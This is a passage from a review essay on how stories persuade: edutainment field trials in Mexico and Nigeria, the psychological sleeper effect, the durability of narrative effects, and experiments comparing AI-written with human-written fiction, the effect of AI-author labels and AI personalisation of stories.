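| How the household could hear the drama | Belief that the community sees violence against women as a serious problem | Would intervene or call the police if a neighbour beat his wife | Signed a petition for a support group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loudspeaker, with an invitation to the communal session | +0.64 SD | +14 points | +18 points |
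| Loudspeaker only | +0.40 SD | +12 points | +6 points (not significant) |
| CD at home | −0.13 SD (not significant) | −1 point (not significant) | +2 points (not significant) |

The public broadcast changed people's views of their community and the private CD did not, although the content was identical. Both versions included the claim that "citizens of Quialana believe that beating women is wrong", but households with a CD had no reason to think that anyone else had heard it. Only about one in four invited households sent someone to the communal session, so part of the effect may have come from knowing about the event. People may also have discussed the drama afterwards, which common knowledge makes easier.

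The evidence is weaker than it appears in the table. Invitations and CDs were assigned at random, but who could hear the loudspeaker depended on the terrain. The two parts of town looked similar in housing data, but they may have differed in unmeasured ways. The estimate of the CD's effect was also imprecise. On an index of all the outcomes, it was −0.05 SD with a standard error of 0.20, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.45 to 0.35 SD. That range includes the average effect of a story in the experiments that Rahmani and colleagues pooled. The study therefore gives some reason to think that public listening matters, but it does not show that private listening has no effect.

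Publicity also made people more pessimistic about whether the next generation of men would be less violent, by about 0.4 SD in households invited to the session compared with CD households. Those invited may have learned from the event how common violence was in their town. People can learn from a public story both that others disapprove of a practice and that many of them do it.

### A television drama about HIV

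A much larger trial in Nigeria found little sign of such social effects. Banerjee, La Ferrara and Orozco-Olvera (2019), in *The Entertaining Way to Behavioral Change*, studied *MTV Shuga*, a television drama about young Africans, sex and HIV. They arranged screenings in 80 urban and suburban locations for about 5,000 people aged 18 to 25. Audiences in 54 randomly chosen locations saw eight 22-minute episodes of *Shuga* over two weekends. Audiences in the other 26 saw *Gidi Up*, a Nigerian series with a similar setting and no health message.

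About eight months after the screenings, people invited to see *Shuga* knew more about HIV (by 0.13 SD), had more favourable attitudes to people living with it (0.10 SD) and scored higher on an index of HIV testing (0.08 SD). These effects are close to the field average of 0.112 SD. The estimates include the roughly one in five invited people who attended neither screening.

The average shift was small, but the share of people who used the researchers' voucher for a free HIV test was about twice as high in the *Shuga* group (about 6%) as in the *Gidi Up* group (about 3%). Among women, the chance of testing positive for chlamydia, a sexually transmitted infection, was 55% lower in the *Shuga* group. But *Shuga* did not increase condom use, even though its characters repeatedly stress it. When the researchers offered a choice between condoms and money, *Shuga* viewers were no more likely to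 take the condoms. This makes it less likely that they were simply trying to please the researchers.

*Shuga*'s effect on HIV knowledge was about 0.45 standard deviations larger for each additional standard deviation of transportation, or absorption in the story. The researchers did not vary absorption, though, so interest in the subject could explain both the absorption and the larger effect.

Banerjee and colleagues then looked for social effects in several ways. In half of the *Shuga* locations, they also showed interviews and statistics about what other young viewers thought after watching, but this made no difference. They gave half of the viewers tickets for up to two friends, which made no overall difference either, although people who brought a friend of the opposite sex learned more about HIV. Viewers came to see their communities as somewhat more accepting of people with HIV, but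 this did not explain the change in their own attitudes. Attitudes also did not change among friends who had not seen the programme.

One explanation for the contrast with Mexico is that a young man can take an HIV test without his neighbours knowing, whereas someone who calls the police about a neighbour needs to know how others will react. The two trials also made different comparisons. Everyone in the Nigerian trial watched in a hall with other people, so it had no equivalent of the Mexican households with a CD. Learning that others have heard a story may have an effect, and further details about their opinions may add little to it.

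For some decisions, members of one family may need to hear a story together. *Father of the bride or steel magnolias* (2022) reports a trial in rural Pakistan of an edutainment programme to delay marriage, aimed at men and boys, women and girls, or both. Fewer girls married as children when the programme reached men, with or without women. Men paid attention to the wider social benefits of delaying marriage only when women had received the programme too.

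### When a whole country can listen

None of these trials measured the effect of a national broadcast, because there is no comparison group if everyone can hear the programme. *New Dawn* was broadcast across Rwanda during the experiment, so Paluck asked the comparison communities not to listen for a year and promised them a stereo and tapes of every episode in return. The Nigerian team held its screenings before *Shuga* was widely available.

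Researchers who study national television often rely on differences in when or where a channel became available. In India, Jensen and Oster (2009) found that women reported finding violence against women less acceptable after cable television arrived in their villages. In Brazil, La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea (2012) found that women had fewer children in areas that could receive Globo, a network whose soap operas usually showed small families. Such studies capture real viewing habits and any social effects of a shared programme. But channels don't expand at random, and a new channel also brings news and advertising, so it is harder to tell how much of the change came from the stories.

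Field trials are also an uncertain guide to a programme's total effect on a country, because researchers recruit the audience. The Nigerian researchers invited 17,224 young people to an initial free film, and only 38% came. They drew their participants from this group, so the results describe people willing to spend part of a weekend at a screening. A broadcast can reach people who wouldn't go to a screening, but they can change channel. In Rwanda, *New Dawn* had three rival programmes on other stations.

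## How long the effects last and whether they grow

Most experiments question people within minutes of the end of a story, but its influence on their lives depends more on what remains weeks later. Some psychologists think that the influence of fiction grows during that time rather than just persisting. If a novel shifts readers' attitudes by 0.3 SD immediately and by 0.2 SD a month later, its effect has partly persisted. The effect would have grown if readers agreed with the novel more after a month than on the day they finished it.

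Psychologists use the term "sleeper effect" for two patterns. In an absolute sleeper effect, a message persuades people more after a delay than immediately afterwards. In a relative sleeper effect, a message's influence fades more slowly than a comparison message's. Suppose a newspaper report and a novel both portray psychiatric patients as dangerous. If the report's influence falls from 0.4 to 0.2 SD over six weeks while the novel's stays at 0.2 SD, the novel has a relative sleeper effect, even though its readers may be no more convinced than they were at first. If the novel's influence instead rises from 0.2 to 0.3 SD, it has an absolute sleeper effect.

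Agreement can also rise over time even if the message persuaded no one. Opinions may drift in the same direction among people who never received the message. The message may also annoy people at first and push them the other way, so a later rise only brings them back to where they started. Researchers therefore need a comparison group that received no message.

### Forgetting that it was fiction

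The usual explanation of an absolute sleeper effect is that people remember a message but stop connecting it with a discounting cue, which is information that gave them a reason to disregard it. Knowing that a story is fiction could be such a cue. A reader may dismiss a character's claim that exercise weakens the heart because it appears in a novel. Two weeks later, the reader may remember the claim but not its source, and may think it came from a doctor or a newspaper.

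Appel and Richter applied this explanation to fiction in *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time* (2007). The explanation requires readers to forget the source faster than the content. Appel and Richter cite research by Marsh, Meade and Roediger (2003), in which people who had just read a story could usually tell that a piece of information came from it, but were less accurate after a week. Readers should remember the content for longer, because those who are absorbed in a story form vivid memories of it.

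General theories of persuasion predict instead that any influence a story has on its readers' beliefs should soon fade. According to the elaboration likelihood model and the similar heuristic-systematic model, a change of mind lasts when people have thought carefully about a message, because this gives them further beliefs that support the new one. Readers who want to know what happens next have little reason to examine a character's remark about exercise.

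### A disputed effect

The idea of the sleeper effect comes from research on American soldiers in the Second World War. Carl Hovland and colleagues reported in 1949 that an army propaganda film had a larger effect on soldiers' opinions after nine weeks than after five days. They suggested that soldiers forgot the source of a message sooner than its content. In 1951, however, Hovland and Walter Weiss found that most people could still name an untrustworthy source when tested later. They concluded that people remember both the message and the source but stop connecting them.

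In *Is It Time to Lay the Sleeper Effect to Rest?*, Gillig and Greenwald (1974) tried to produce the effect in seven experiments with 656 people. Participants watched recorded messages against penicillin or routine medical check-ups, or in favour of large doses of vitamin C. In the first two experiments, the untrustworthy source was a "nature therapist" who opposed modern medicine. In the others, the researchers told participants that the message was not necessarily based on facts, which is close to labelling it fiction.

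Agreement with these messages was almost the same after 10 to 14 days as immediately afterwards. The experiments were large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting a rise of half a point on a 15-point scale. Agreement with credible sources fell, at least among people who had not heard counterarguments beforehand, which narrowed the gap in agreement between the two kinds of source. Gillig and Greenwald pointed out that earlier laboratory studies had called this narrowing a sleeper effect without finding a significant rise in persuasion. They wrote that they did not know where to find the effect, if it existed, although about three-quarters of the recent textbooks on their shelves treated it as established.

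Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues (1988), in *In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects*, found the sleeper effect under narrow conditions. Three of their early experiments produced significant rises in agreement, but none of the rises was significant when they repeated the experiments. They eventually got better results by having people write down a message's main arguments, then giving them a discounting cue (information that undermines the message) and immediately asking how far they trusted the source. In their last experiment, people rated their agreement after reading a message and a note that undermined it, and again six weeks later. Agreement rose by about 0.3 SD if the note came after the full-length message, but not if it came first.

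These results led them to a different explanation, in which the message and the cue act like two opposing messages whose effects fade at different rates. A sleeper effect occurs if the two effects almost cancel out at first and the cue's effect then fades faster.

*The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004) combined 72 data sets from 24 reports. On average, the researchers in these studies retested people after about 18 days.

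| What people received | Average change between the first and later test (SD) |
|---|---|
| Message with a credible source | −0.21 |
| Message with no cue | −0.11 |
| Message with a discounting cue | +0.08 |
| No message | +0.08 |

Agreement rose slightly among people who received a discounting cue, but it rose just as much among people who received no message. The average result is therefore a relative sleeper effect. An absolute sleeper effect of about 0.25 SD appeared when the cue came after the message and people were able and motivated to think about the message, for example because they read it more than once or it affected them personally. The rise was also larger when the cue had initially removed most of the message's influence.

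Fiction does not meet these conditions well. Readers usually know that a book is a novel before they open it, so the cue comes before the message. They read for the plot and seldom evaluate the claims in it. The label "fiction" also made little difference to beliefs in Green and Brock's experiments, and if a cue hardly reduces persuasion at first, there is little for persuasion to recover later. However, Kumkale and Albarracín included only messages that contained arguments, so their conditions may not apply to stories, and experiments with fiction are needed to find out whether its influence grows.

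### Eighty-one readers in Cologne

Appel and Richter ran such an experiment with 81 people, mostly students. They used a 19-page German version of "The Kidnapping", a story that Gerrig and Prentice had written for their research. In the story, the parents and friends of a student named Brad stage his kidnapping with the help of an actor, and Brad believes that a radical political group has taken him prisoner. Appel and Richter moved the story to Heidelberg and added a love story, because readers in a pilot study had found the text rather unlike literature.

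The story's characters make 16 claims about the real world, eight true and eight false. The researchers wrote two versions, so that a claim that was true in one ("exercise strengthens your heart and lungs") was reversed in the other. Twenty-nine people read each version, and a comparison group of 23 read an extract from a different novel that didn't mention any of these topics. Half the participants answered questions about the claims immediately, and the other half two weeks later. Each person answered only once, so nobody could repeat an earlier answer.

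Participants rated their agreement with each statement and their certainty, both on nine-point scales. The table gives the difference between the story's readers and the comparison group. A negative number for agreement means readers had moved away from the truth.

| Measure | Tested at once | Tested after two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the truth, after a false claim | −0.34 | −0.61 |
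| Agreement with the truth, after a true claim | 0.00 | +0.15 |
| Certainty, after a false claim | −0.21 | −0.05 |
| Certainty, after a true claim | +0.38 | +0.12 |

False claims shifted beliefs in both groups, by about a third of a point immediately and three-fifths of a point after two weeks. Both shifts were statistically significant, so the experiment is fairly good evidence that a story's influence on factual beliefs can last two weeks.

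The evidence for growth is weaker. Only 29 story readers took the test at each time, and an experiment with groups this small can reliably detect only differences of about three-quarters of a standard deviation or more. The effect of false claims was 0.27 points larger in the delayed group. Based on the standard errors Appel and Richter report, the 95% confidence interval for this increase runs from roughly −0.1 to 0.6, so the data are consistent with no growth.

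The significant result comes from a different comparison, the gap between true and false claims, which widened from 0.34 to 0.76 points (*p* < .05). Using the gap helps by removing any drift that affects all the answers equally. But about a third of the widening came from the true claims, where readers in the delayed group agreed slightly more with the truth, and this part does not reflect false information gaining influence.

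The evidence that certainty changes over time is also inconclusive. Appel and Richter expected false claims to make readers less sure of their answers at first, and this doubt to disappear as readers absorbed the new information into what they knew. Such a change would matter because people are more likely to act on beliefs they feel sure about. The averages fit the prediction, and certainty differed significantly between true and false claims only in the immediate test. But the change in this difference over time was not significant (*p* = .32).

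People who enjoy hard thinking were no more or less influenced by the false claims than other people. This counts against the general theories, which tie lasting change to careful thought. Appel and Richter did not test whether readers had forgotten the source. They suggest testing this by reminding people of the story just before the delayed questions. If forgetting the source explains the growth in influence, the reminder should remove it.

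The experiment also measured only factual beliefs. Knowing that a story is fiction is a good reason to doubt its claims about the heart, but a much weaker reason to doubt a moral judgement it prompts. A reader can conclude from a novel that torturing monkeys is wrong without believing that the monkey existed. If knowing that the story was fiction never weakened that judgement, forgetting that it was fiction can't strengthen it. Moral judgements that rest on factual beliefs, such as views on day passes, could still change along with those beliefs.

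No direct replication seems to have appeared, but the idea that the effects grow has spread. *Stories in Action*, a 2023 review, says the effects of stories may increase over a week or two and describes Appel and Richter's experiment as support. It also repeats the claim that readers held their changed beliefs with more certainty after two weeks.

Related studies give mixed support. In *How Does Fiction Reading Influence Empathy?*, Bal and Veltkamp predicted an absolute sleeper effect for empathy, reasoning that people remember information better when it comes as a story. Only one of their two experiments found the predicted rise. In the experiment by Daniel Batson and colleagues, students' attitudes to murderers improved after a delay, which also fits a growing effect. Appel and Richter cite a study by Gibson and Zillmann (1994), in which vivid examples of carjackings distorted people's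 picture of the crime more after a week than immediately. The examples were not fiction, so a delayed rise may not require people to forget that a story was invented. People may simply remember vivid cases better than statistics.

### Stories compared with other messages over time

*Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research* (Oschatz and Marker, 2020) pooled 14 studies that tested people immediately and again between one day and six months later, after 62 days on average. All but two of the studies were about health. They compared a single story with a non-narrative message, such as a brochure or an expert interview. Appel and Richter's experiment, one of the 14, doesn't quite fit because its comparison group also read a story.

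| Outcome | Story's advantage at once (SD) | Story's advantage later (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| All outcomes | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Attitudes | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Intentions | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Beliefs | 0.02 (not significant) | 0.11 (not significant) |
| Behaviour | Not measured | 0.15 |

The overall advantage did not differ significantly between the two times (*p* = .12). For beliefs, the outcome closest to what Appel and Richter measured, stories had no clear advantage at either time. In the seven studies that definitely used fiction, the delayed advantage was smaller than the overall average, at 0.08 SD, and its interval just included zero. It was similar (0.11 SD) in the studies that definitely used true stories. The three studies that did not specify which kind they used must therefore have raised the overall average.

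Oschatz and Marker also estimated how much of the immediate advantage went through absorption. The calculation uses the same two quantities as any mediation analysis. The effect of the story form on transportation (*a*) was 0.21, and the relationship between transportation and persuasion (*b*) was 0.05:

*a* × *b* = 0.21 × 0.05 ≈ 0.01

The direct effect, which did not go through transportation, was 0.13. Transportation therefore accounts for only about 7% of the total effect of 0.14, and something else about the stories explains the rest. The indirect effect through transportation was statistically significant, but the researchers advise caution because few studies had measured transportation. The value of *b* is also far below the correlations with beliefs and attitudes that van Laer and colleagues found.

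For the delayed outcomes, *b* was 0.03 and the indirect effect was no longer significant. Transportation did not explain why stories still had an advantage weeks later, which is a problem for the idea that it makes persuasion last. But the delayed estimate of 0.03 and the immediate estimate of 0.05 are too close together, and both too uncertain, to show that transportation matters less after a delay.

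### Whether the advantage really lasts

Oschatz and Marker conclude that the advantage of stories lasts for up to six months. One of their own results casts doubt on this. They tested whether the advantage was smaller in studies with longer follow-ups and found a slope of −0.002 (*p* = .037), which they describe as close to zero. They recorded the delays in days, however, so the slope is presumably the change per day. Over the average delay of 62 days, it amounts to:

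−0.002 × 62 ≈ −0.12

That is most of the initial 0.14 SD advantage. A line with this slope passing through 0.16 SD at 62 days would reach zero at about 142 days, well before six months.

This does not prove that the advantage disappears. The published slope is rounded, and it comes from comparing different studies rather than following the same people over time. Laboratory studies had a larger delayed advantage than field studies (0.36 against 0.11 SD). If laboratory studies also tended to have shorter follow-ups, this alone could produce a downward slope. Still, the result makes it hard to be confident about the later months of the period.

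Even a perfectly stable advantage wouldn't show that a story's influence lasts. Oschatz and Marker measured the difference between two messages' effects, which can stay the same while both effects change. The table gives three invented cases, with each message's effect measured against no message.

| Invented case | Effect of the story (SD) | Effect of the other message (SD) | Story's advantage (SD) |
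|---|---|---|---|
| Both fade | 0.44, later 0.21 | 0.30, later 0.05 | 0.14, later 0.16 |
| Both last | 0.44, later 0.46 | 0.30, later 0.30 | 0.14, later 0.16 |
| Both grow | 0.44, later 0.56 | 0.30, later 0.40 | 0.14, later 0.16 |

The pooled result is consistent with all three cases. Oschatz and Marker favour the first, because people encounter so many other messages that the effect of any one should wear off. Kumkale and Albarracín found that ordinary messages lost influence within weeks, which also makes fading seem more likely.

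If both effects fade while the gap between them stays the same, the story loses a smaller share of its influence than the other message does, which is a relative sleeper effect. In the first case, the story keeps about half of its effect and the other message keeps only a sixth. Had both lost half, the story's advantage would have shrunk from 0.14 to 0.07 SD.

### Follow-ups against no message or a placebo

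Researchers can tell whether a story's own effect lasts only by comparing its audience with people who received a placebo or no message. Several of the trials described earlier did this and still found effects at follow-up, from four weeks for *Little Mosque on the Prairie* to 15 months for the Tanzanian radio drama about forced marriage.

These trials are better evidence that effects last than the pooled comparison of stories with other messages, but they don't establish that effects grow. The trials also differ from reading a book alone. Villagers in Tanzania could discuss the drama with neighbours who had heard it too, which may have helped its effects last.

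Some effects of a story last longer than others, as with the Tanzanian drama's effects on attitudes and perceived norms. *Reading a book can change your mind, but only some changes last* reports a similar split among readers of *The Omnivore's Dilemma*, a non-fiction book about food. Some changes in their attitudes remained a year later, while others had faded. According to the study, such long follow-ups are rare. Most research on attitude change uses a few minutes of recorded material or a few pages of text, and tests people again within hours or days.

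## Whether AI-written stories absorb and persuade readers

People wrote the stories in all the experiments described so far. An AI's story could affect readers differently because the text may be more or less gripping than a person's, or because readers may respond to the belief that an AI wrote it.

Researchers can separate the effect of a story's text from the effect of readers' beliefs about who wrote it by changing one at a time. They can test the effect of the text by giving people a human or an AI story without naming the author. They can test the effect of belief by giving everyone the same story and telling some readers that a person wrote it and others that an AI did. Comparing an AI story labelled as AI with a human story labelled as human would mix the two effects.

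### Comparing the texts

Chu and Liu (2024), in *Can AI tell good stories?*, tested both absorption and persuasion in three preregistered experiments, meaning that they recorded their plans in advance. They compared stories by GPT-4, then the newest model behind ChatGPT, with human stories that social scientists had used in research and interventions. The AI stories were often as absorbing and persuasive as the human ones, and they generally provoked less counterarguing. However, *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* (2024), the University of Florida's summary of the research, says that the AI stories persuaded people equally well but transported them less.

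If stories persuade mainly by reducing objections, the AI stories should have been more persuasive, because readers argued with them less. This may be because a bland story gives readers less to object to but also less to be moved by. An article in The Conversation about the findings reports that the AI stories tended to have longer sentences and paragraphs, while human writers varied their style more.

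Appel, Malecki and colleagues (2025), in *I, ChatGPT*, used far more stories. They asked 100 German students to write an entertaining story of up to 400 words, each on a different subject, such as a creative saleswoman. In September 2023, they gave the same 100 tasks to ChatGPT running the older model GPT-3.5. Then 380 people each read one randomly chosen story from the 200, without any mention of AI.

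| Rating (1 to 7) | Students' stories | AI stories | Students' advantage (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transportation | 4.90 | 4.65 | 0.21 |
| Enjoyment | 4.89 | 4.94 | −0.04 (not significant) |
| Novelty | 3.99 | 4.08 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Appreciation (for example, finding the story thought-provoking) | 3.59 | 3.59 | 0.00 (not significant) |

The students' stories were more absorbing, but the difference was only just significant (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.41 SD). The difference was 0.25 points, the same as between intact and scrambled stories in the earlier test of the Transportation Scale.

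ChatGPT used fewer personal pronouns than the students and hardly ever wrote "I". In a mediation analysis, this accounted for 0.18 of the 0.25-point difference in absorption. The explanation is plausible, because a narrator who says "I" gives readers a viewpoint to adopt. But the researchers did not experimentally vary pronoun use, and first-person stories may differ from others in many other ways. The students' stories were also longer, at about 406 words compared with 318 for ChatGPT's. Length did not significantly explain the difference in absorption, but the estimate was very imprecise because the two sets of stories overlapped so little in length.

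### Why one pair of stories is not enough

Stories by the same kind of author vary a lot in how much they absorb readers. In an experiment reported in *Creative Artificial Intelligence and Narrative Transportation* (Messingschlager and Appel, 2022), two short stories by human authors had average transportation scores of 4.36 and 4.90. An AI story that scored 4.65 with the same readers would seem more absorbing than the first and less absorbing than the second. A researcher who compared it with only one human story could reach either conclusion, depending on the story, and recruiting more readers would not help.

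Suppose that AI and human stories are equally absorbing on average, but individual stories of each kind vary with a standard deviation of *s*. If researchers pick *n* stories of each kind at random, the difference between the two averages will typically be about:

*s* × √(2 ÷ *n*)

With *s* = 0.4 points, this is 0.57 points for one pair of stories, 0.33 for three stories of each kind and 0.06 for 100. Chance differences between stories could therefore easily produce a 0.25-point gap between one pair, but not in the comparison by Appel and colleagues. In *Do readers prefer AI-generated Italian short stories?* (Farrell, 2026), 20 people read two stories by ChatGPT-4o and one by the novelist Alberto Moravia. The results may reflect readers' opinion of that Moravia story more than their opinion of human fiction in general.

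### Newer AI fiction

In a more recent study, *Bot or not* (2026), Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg had 1,498 adults read either a human story or one by ChatGPT. Readers rated the AI stories as better and more absorbing, the opposite of what Appel and colleagues found. Improvements in the technology may be part of the reason. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, which gives a total of 1,682 participants for the published study, reports that there were only three stories of each kind, so the result depends heavily on which stories the researchers chose.

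Results also depend on who the human writers and readers are. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) reports a 2024 finding that AI stories passed three to ten times fewer creativity tests than stories by successful professional authors. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro with writers from leading American creative writing programmes. The models and the writers each produced passages of up to 450 words in the style of a famous author. Readers then chose the better passage in each pair without knowing who had written either one.

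When the models worked only from instructions and examples, 28 readers with creative writing training strongly preferred the human passages, but 516 other readers with a college education tended to prefer the AI's. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o, training it further on each author's complete works. After that, the readers with writing training chose the AI passage about 58% of the time, and the other readers about 70%. Further training could therefore overcome the weakness that experts had noticed, even in a model that has since been replaced.

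These readers judged quality and style, which differ from absorption and persuasion. In Kidd and Castano's experiment, prize-winning fiction was about as absorbing as popular fiction. A passage that readers rate higher for style may therefore influence their beliefs no more than one they rate lower.

People may also respond differently to stories when they are buying books. Holloway's *AI-Generated Stories Outperform Human Writing in Reader Ratings* mentions a study of more than 14,000 self-published books in which those with signs of AI writing sold worse than the others. But sales also depend on covers, marketing and the author's reputation, so lower sales don't show that the stories were less gripping.

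### What long fiction demands

An AI model that can write a good page may still be unable to write a good novel. In *Can We Fall in Love with AI Fiction?*, the literary scholar Elkins (2026) finds it puzzling that models still struggle to write compelling long fiction even though developers have trained them on thousands of novels. Elkins calls this the "AI-Fiction Paradox" and explains it by three demands of novel writing.

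Events in a story should surprise readers when they happen but seem inevitable afterwards. Readers of *Pride and Prejudice* can't see at first how Elizabeth and Darcy could marry, but later realise how well they suit each other. Language models normally write from beginning to end, so they settle the early chapters before working out what those chapters need to set up.

Second, later events in a novel change the importance of earlier details. A dinner guest in a murder mystery may seem irrelevant until he turns out to be the killer. In most non-fiction, writers repeat or emphasise what is important, so models learn to rely on cues that a good mystery writer deliberately makes misleading.

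Third, a novel has to coordinate emotion across its words, sentences, scenes and whole story. The prose has to become tenser long before the climax. Elkins cites Tian and colleagues (2024), who found that AI stories were uniformly positive and less tense than human ones. Appel and colleagues also found more positive emotion words in ChatGPT's stories than in the students' (5.5% against 3.6% of all words), but this did not explain why readers were less absorbed in ChatGPT's stories.

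Much of the evidence for these limits comes from older models, and some of it concerns reading rather than writing. In a 2024 test that Elkins cites, models judged claims about novels correctly 59.8% of the time when a single sentence was enough to check the claim, but only 41.6% when they had to combine information from the whole book. The first two demands are mainly a problem for a model that writes a book in one go. A system that outlines, drafts and revises can go back and plant a clue, as human novelists do. Elkins accepts this, reports that the same model writes markedly different novels depending on how people use it, and does not expect the limits to last.

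Elkins regards the flatness of current AI fiction as an accidental safeguard against manipulation. The safeguard is probably weak, because a story doesn't have to be a great novel to change attitudes. A scene of about 940 words about a monkey shifted Polish readers' attitudes to animals.

### AI stories in a dispute about schools

AI can also write stories based on real people's experiences. Overney, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making*, worked with an American school district that was considering a controversial plan to redraw its school zones, which could change which schools children attend. The AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet turned residents' comments into 190 stories, each combining several people's comments in the voice of one fictional narrator. The team discarded 66 of the stories and edited another 44.

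In a separate experiment, 198 parents from across the United States read four such stories about changing school zones, two in favour and two against. One group read versions that focused on people's experiences, a second read versions that focused on their opinions, a third read a mixture, and a fourth read lightly edited comments from residents. The parents then rated their responses on five-point scales.

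Experience-heavy stories drew more respect for the people behind them than opinion-heavy ones did (3.72 against 3.29), and more trust (3.64 against 3.26). Mixed stories also drew more respect than opinion-heavy ones (3.77). In interviews with residents of the district, some people with strong views accepted the events in a story as real but rejected the narrator's conclusion. This may explain the result, since what happened to someone is harder to dispute than their view of what should be done about it.

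The versions did not differ in how much they changed parents' own positions on school zones. This is only weak evidence that AI stories can't persuade, because every parent read stories on both sides and opposing effects could have cancelled out. The experiment also compared different kinds of AI story, so it doesn't show whether a human writer would have earned more or less respect.

A believable story can also misrepresent its sources. When team members checked 20 of the AI's stories, they judged the narrator's voice believable 97% of the time but found the citations to residents' comments correct only 55% of the time. Such errors could matter in a public dispute, where readers may treat the stories as evidence of what their neighbours think.

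After the parents gave their ratings, the researchers told those who had read AI stories how the stories were written. Many didn't mind, but some were upset and thought less of the stories.

### What an AI label does

Messingschlager and Appel tested how being told in advance who wrote a story affects transportation. In their first experiment, 325 people in Germany read one of two human-written stories, about a couple's final goodbye or a couple late for a flight. Half were told that an AI had written it, and half that a person called Mika J. Baker had. Average transportation was 4.35 with the AI label and 4.91 with the human one, a difference of 0.45 SD.

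The second experiment, with 489 Americans, produced the same difference of 0.45 SD for stories about everyday life. For science fiction about robots, the difference was 0.17 SD and not statistically significant (*p* = .060). Messingschlager and Appel suggest that readers doubt whether an AI can understand human experience but consider it better suited to writing stories about advanced technology.

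The data support this explanation only partly. With the AI label, science fiction was no more absorbing than everyday fiction. The label made less difference to science fiction mainly because readers found it less absorbing than everyday fiction when they thought a person had written it. A much larger project also gives reason to doubt that a story's subject changes the label's effect. PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* describes 16 experiments with 27,491 participants, in which AI labels lowered ratings of the same text whether its characters were humans, aliens, animals or robots. According to the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*, presenting the AI as more human or as a person's collaborator did not reliably improve ratings either. However, these experiments measured responses such as enjoyment, so science fiction could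 still be an exception for absorption.

In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) found no reliable penalty for an AI label when 254 Americans rated one of two very short stories by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On an index of enjoyment, creativity, originality and willingness to recommend the story, the stories averaged 4.72 out of 7 with a human label and 4.52 with an AI label. The difference is about 0.14 SD, but with roughly 80 people in each group, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.45 SD, so the study is consistent with either no penalty or a fairly large one.

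The label had a much clearer effect on how long readers thought the story took to write. They typically estimated 148 minutes when it was labeled as human-written and 6 minutes when it was labeled as AI-written. Readers who gave longer estimates also enjoyed the story more. Apparent effort may increase enjoyment, but people may also assume that a story they like took longer to write.

### Whether a label also reduces persuasion

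An AI label that makes a story less absorbing should also make it less persuasive, but perhaps only slightly. The expected loss is the drop in absorption multiplied by *b*, the effect of absorption on beliefs. Van Laer and colleagues found a correlation of .26 between absorption and beliefs. If that correlation were entirely causal, a label that lowered absorption by 0.45 SD would lower persuasion by about 0.12 SD. If *b* were 0.05, as Oschatz and Marker estimated, the loss would be only about 0.02 SD. The average effect on beliefs in the experiments with films and broadcasts was 0.32 SD, so the label would remove about 7% to 37% of such an effect.

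The loss could be larger if the label also makes readers more critical. Chu and Liu found that AI labels consistently reduced transportation and increased counterarguing. They don't mention any effect of the label on persuasion in their abstract, so we can't assume that a label protects readers' beliefs just because it makes a story less absorbing.

Green and Brock found that labeling a story as fiction had little effect on readers' beliefs, but the label didn't reduce absorption either. An AI label might protect readers more from persuasion if it does reduce absorption. That protection might also last longer than the usual explanation of the sleeper effect would suggest, which is that a message becomes more persuasive as people forget their reason for discounting it. Readers who later forgot the AI label would still lack the vivid memories that absorption creates.

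An AI label may change people's behavior less than their ratings. In *Preferences for Human vs. AI-Generated Stories*, more than 650 people read a story by ChatGPT. They said they preferred human authors, but most invested as much time and money in the story when it carried an AI label as when it didn't.

A label also has to be noticed to affect readers. Todasco and Cesare excluded 43 of their 300 participants because they could not correctly say who the stated author was, though they had been told just before reading a story of about 200 words. Outside experiments, stories may carry no honest label. *StoryScope* (2026) warns that sellers increasingly mislead readers into buying AI-generated books under human authors' names. In Sears and Weisberg's experiment, readers found stories better and more absorbing when they believed a person had written them, so a false human label could make an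 AI story more influential.

Many readers can't tell whether AI wrote a story unless it is labeled. In the study by Appel and colleagues, readers were not significantly more likely to attribute a story to AI when AI had written it than when a student had. Only people who had used chatbots more than average could tell the difference. Readers who suspected an AI author were slightly less absorbed, whether AI or a student had written the story. Their suspicion may have made the story less absorbing, or they may have suspected AI because they found the story dull.

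## What personalisation adds

Personalisation means fitting a story to facts about one reader, such as where they live or what worries them. An AI can do this for each reader, while a novelist writes a single text for all of them. If personalisation makes stories more persuasive, an AI could influence people more than human writers do, even if its prose is no more absorbing.

### What can be fitted to a reader

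The setting is the easiest thing to change. An AI could move "Murder at the Mall" from Ohio to the reader's own shopping centre, which the reader can easily picture. But people who know a place can check the story against it. They may remember, for example, that their town has no psychiatric hospital. It is unclear whether a familiar setting makes readers harder to persuade, because the early finding with university students did not replicate.

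An AI could also give Joan the reader's age and job, or make the reader the main character. This should make identification easier. In a story about health, seeing someone similar succeed may convince readers that they could do the same. Readers will easily spot mistakes, because they know their own lives better than the AI does. But matching the protagonist to the reader can defeat a story's purpose. A version of *Little Mosque on the Prairie* with only white characters would have taught its white viewers nothing about Muslims.

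An AI can personalise a story by changing its moral vocabulary while keeping the events the same. A story against whaling could describe the hunt as cruel if the reader cares most about harm, or as a national disgrace if the reader values loyalty. Persuasion researchers call this moral reframing. It may fail if the AI guesses the reader's values wrongly, or if the reader notices the attempt.

Finally, the plot can centre on an obstacle the reader faces. A story about quitting smoking could be set in the situation where this reader usually relapses. However, a chain of events that is believable in one person's life may seem contrived in another's.

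### A story about one's own future

Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) personalised the setting, protagonist and plot together in *The As-If Machine*. Their system helps people write about their own lives in a future where some public risk has become real. People first answer questions about their routines and circumstances, and the software turns the answers into a profile. Four AI agents then use the profile, each running the language model GPT-4.1-mini with different instructions.

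1. The Initializer writes an opening in which the event begins during this person's ordinary life. The participant sees this text at the top of the page.
2. The Predictor forecasts how the event would affect this person.
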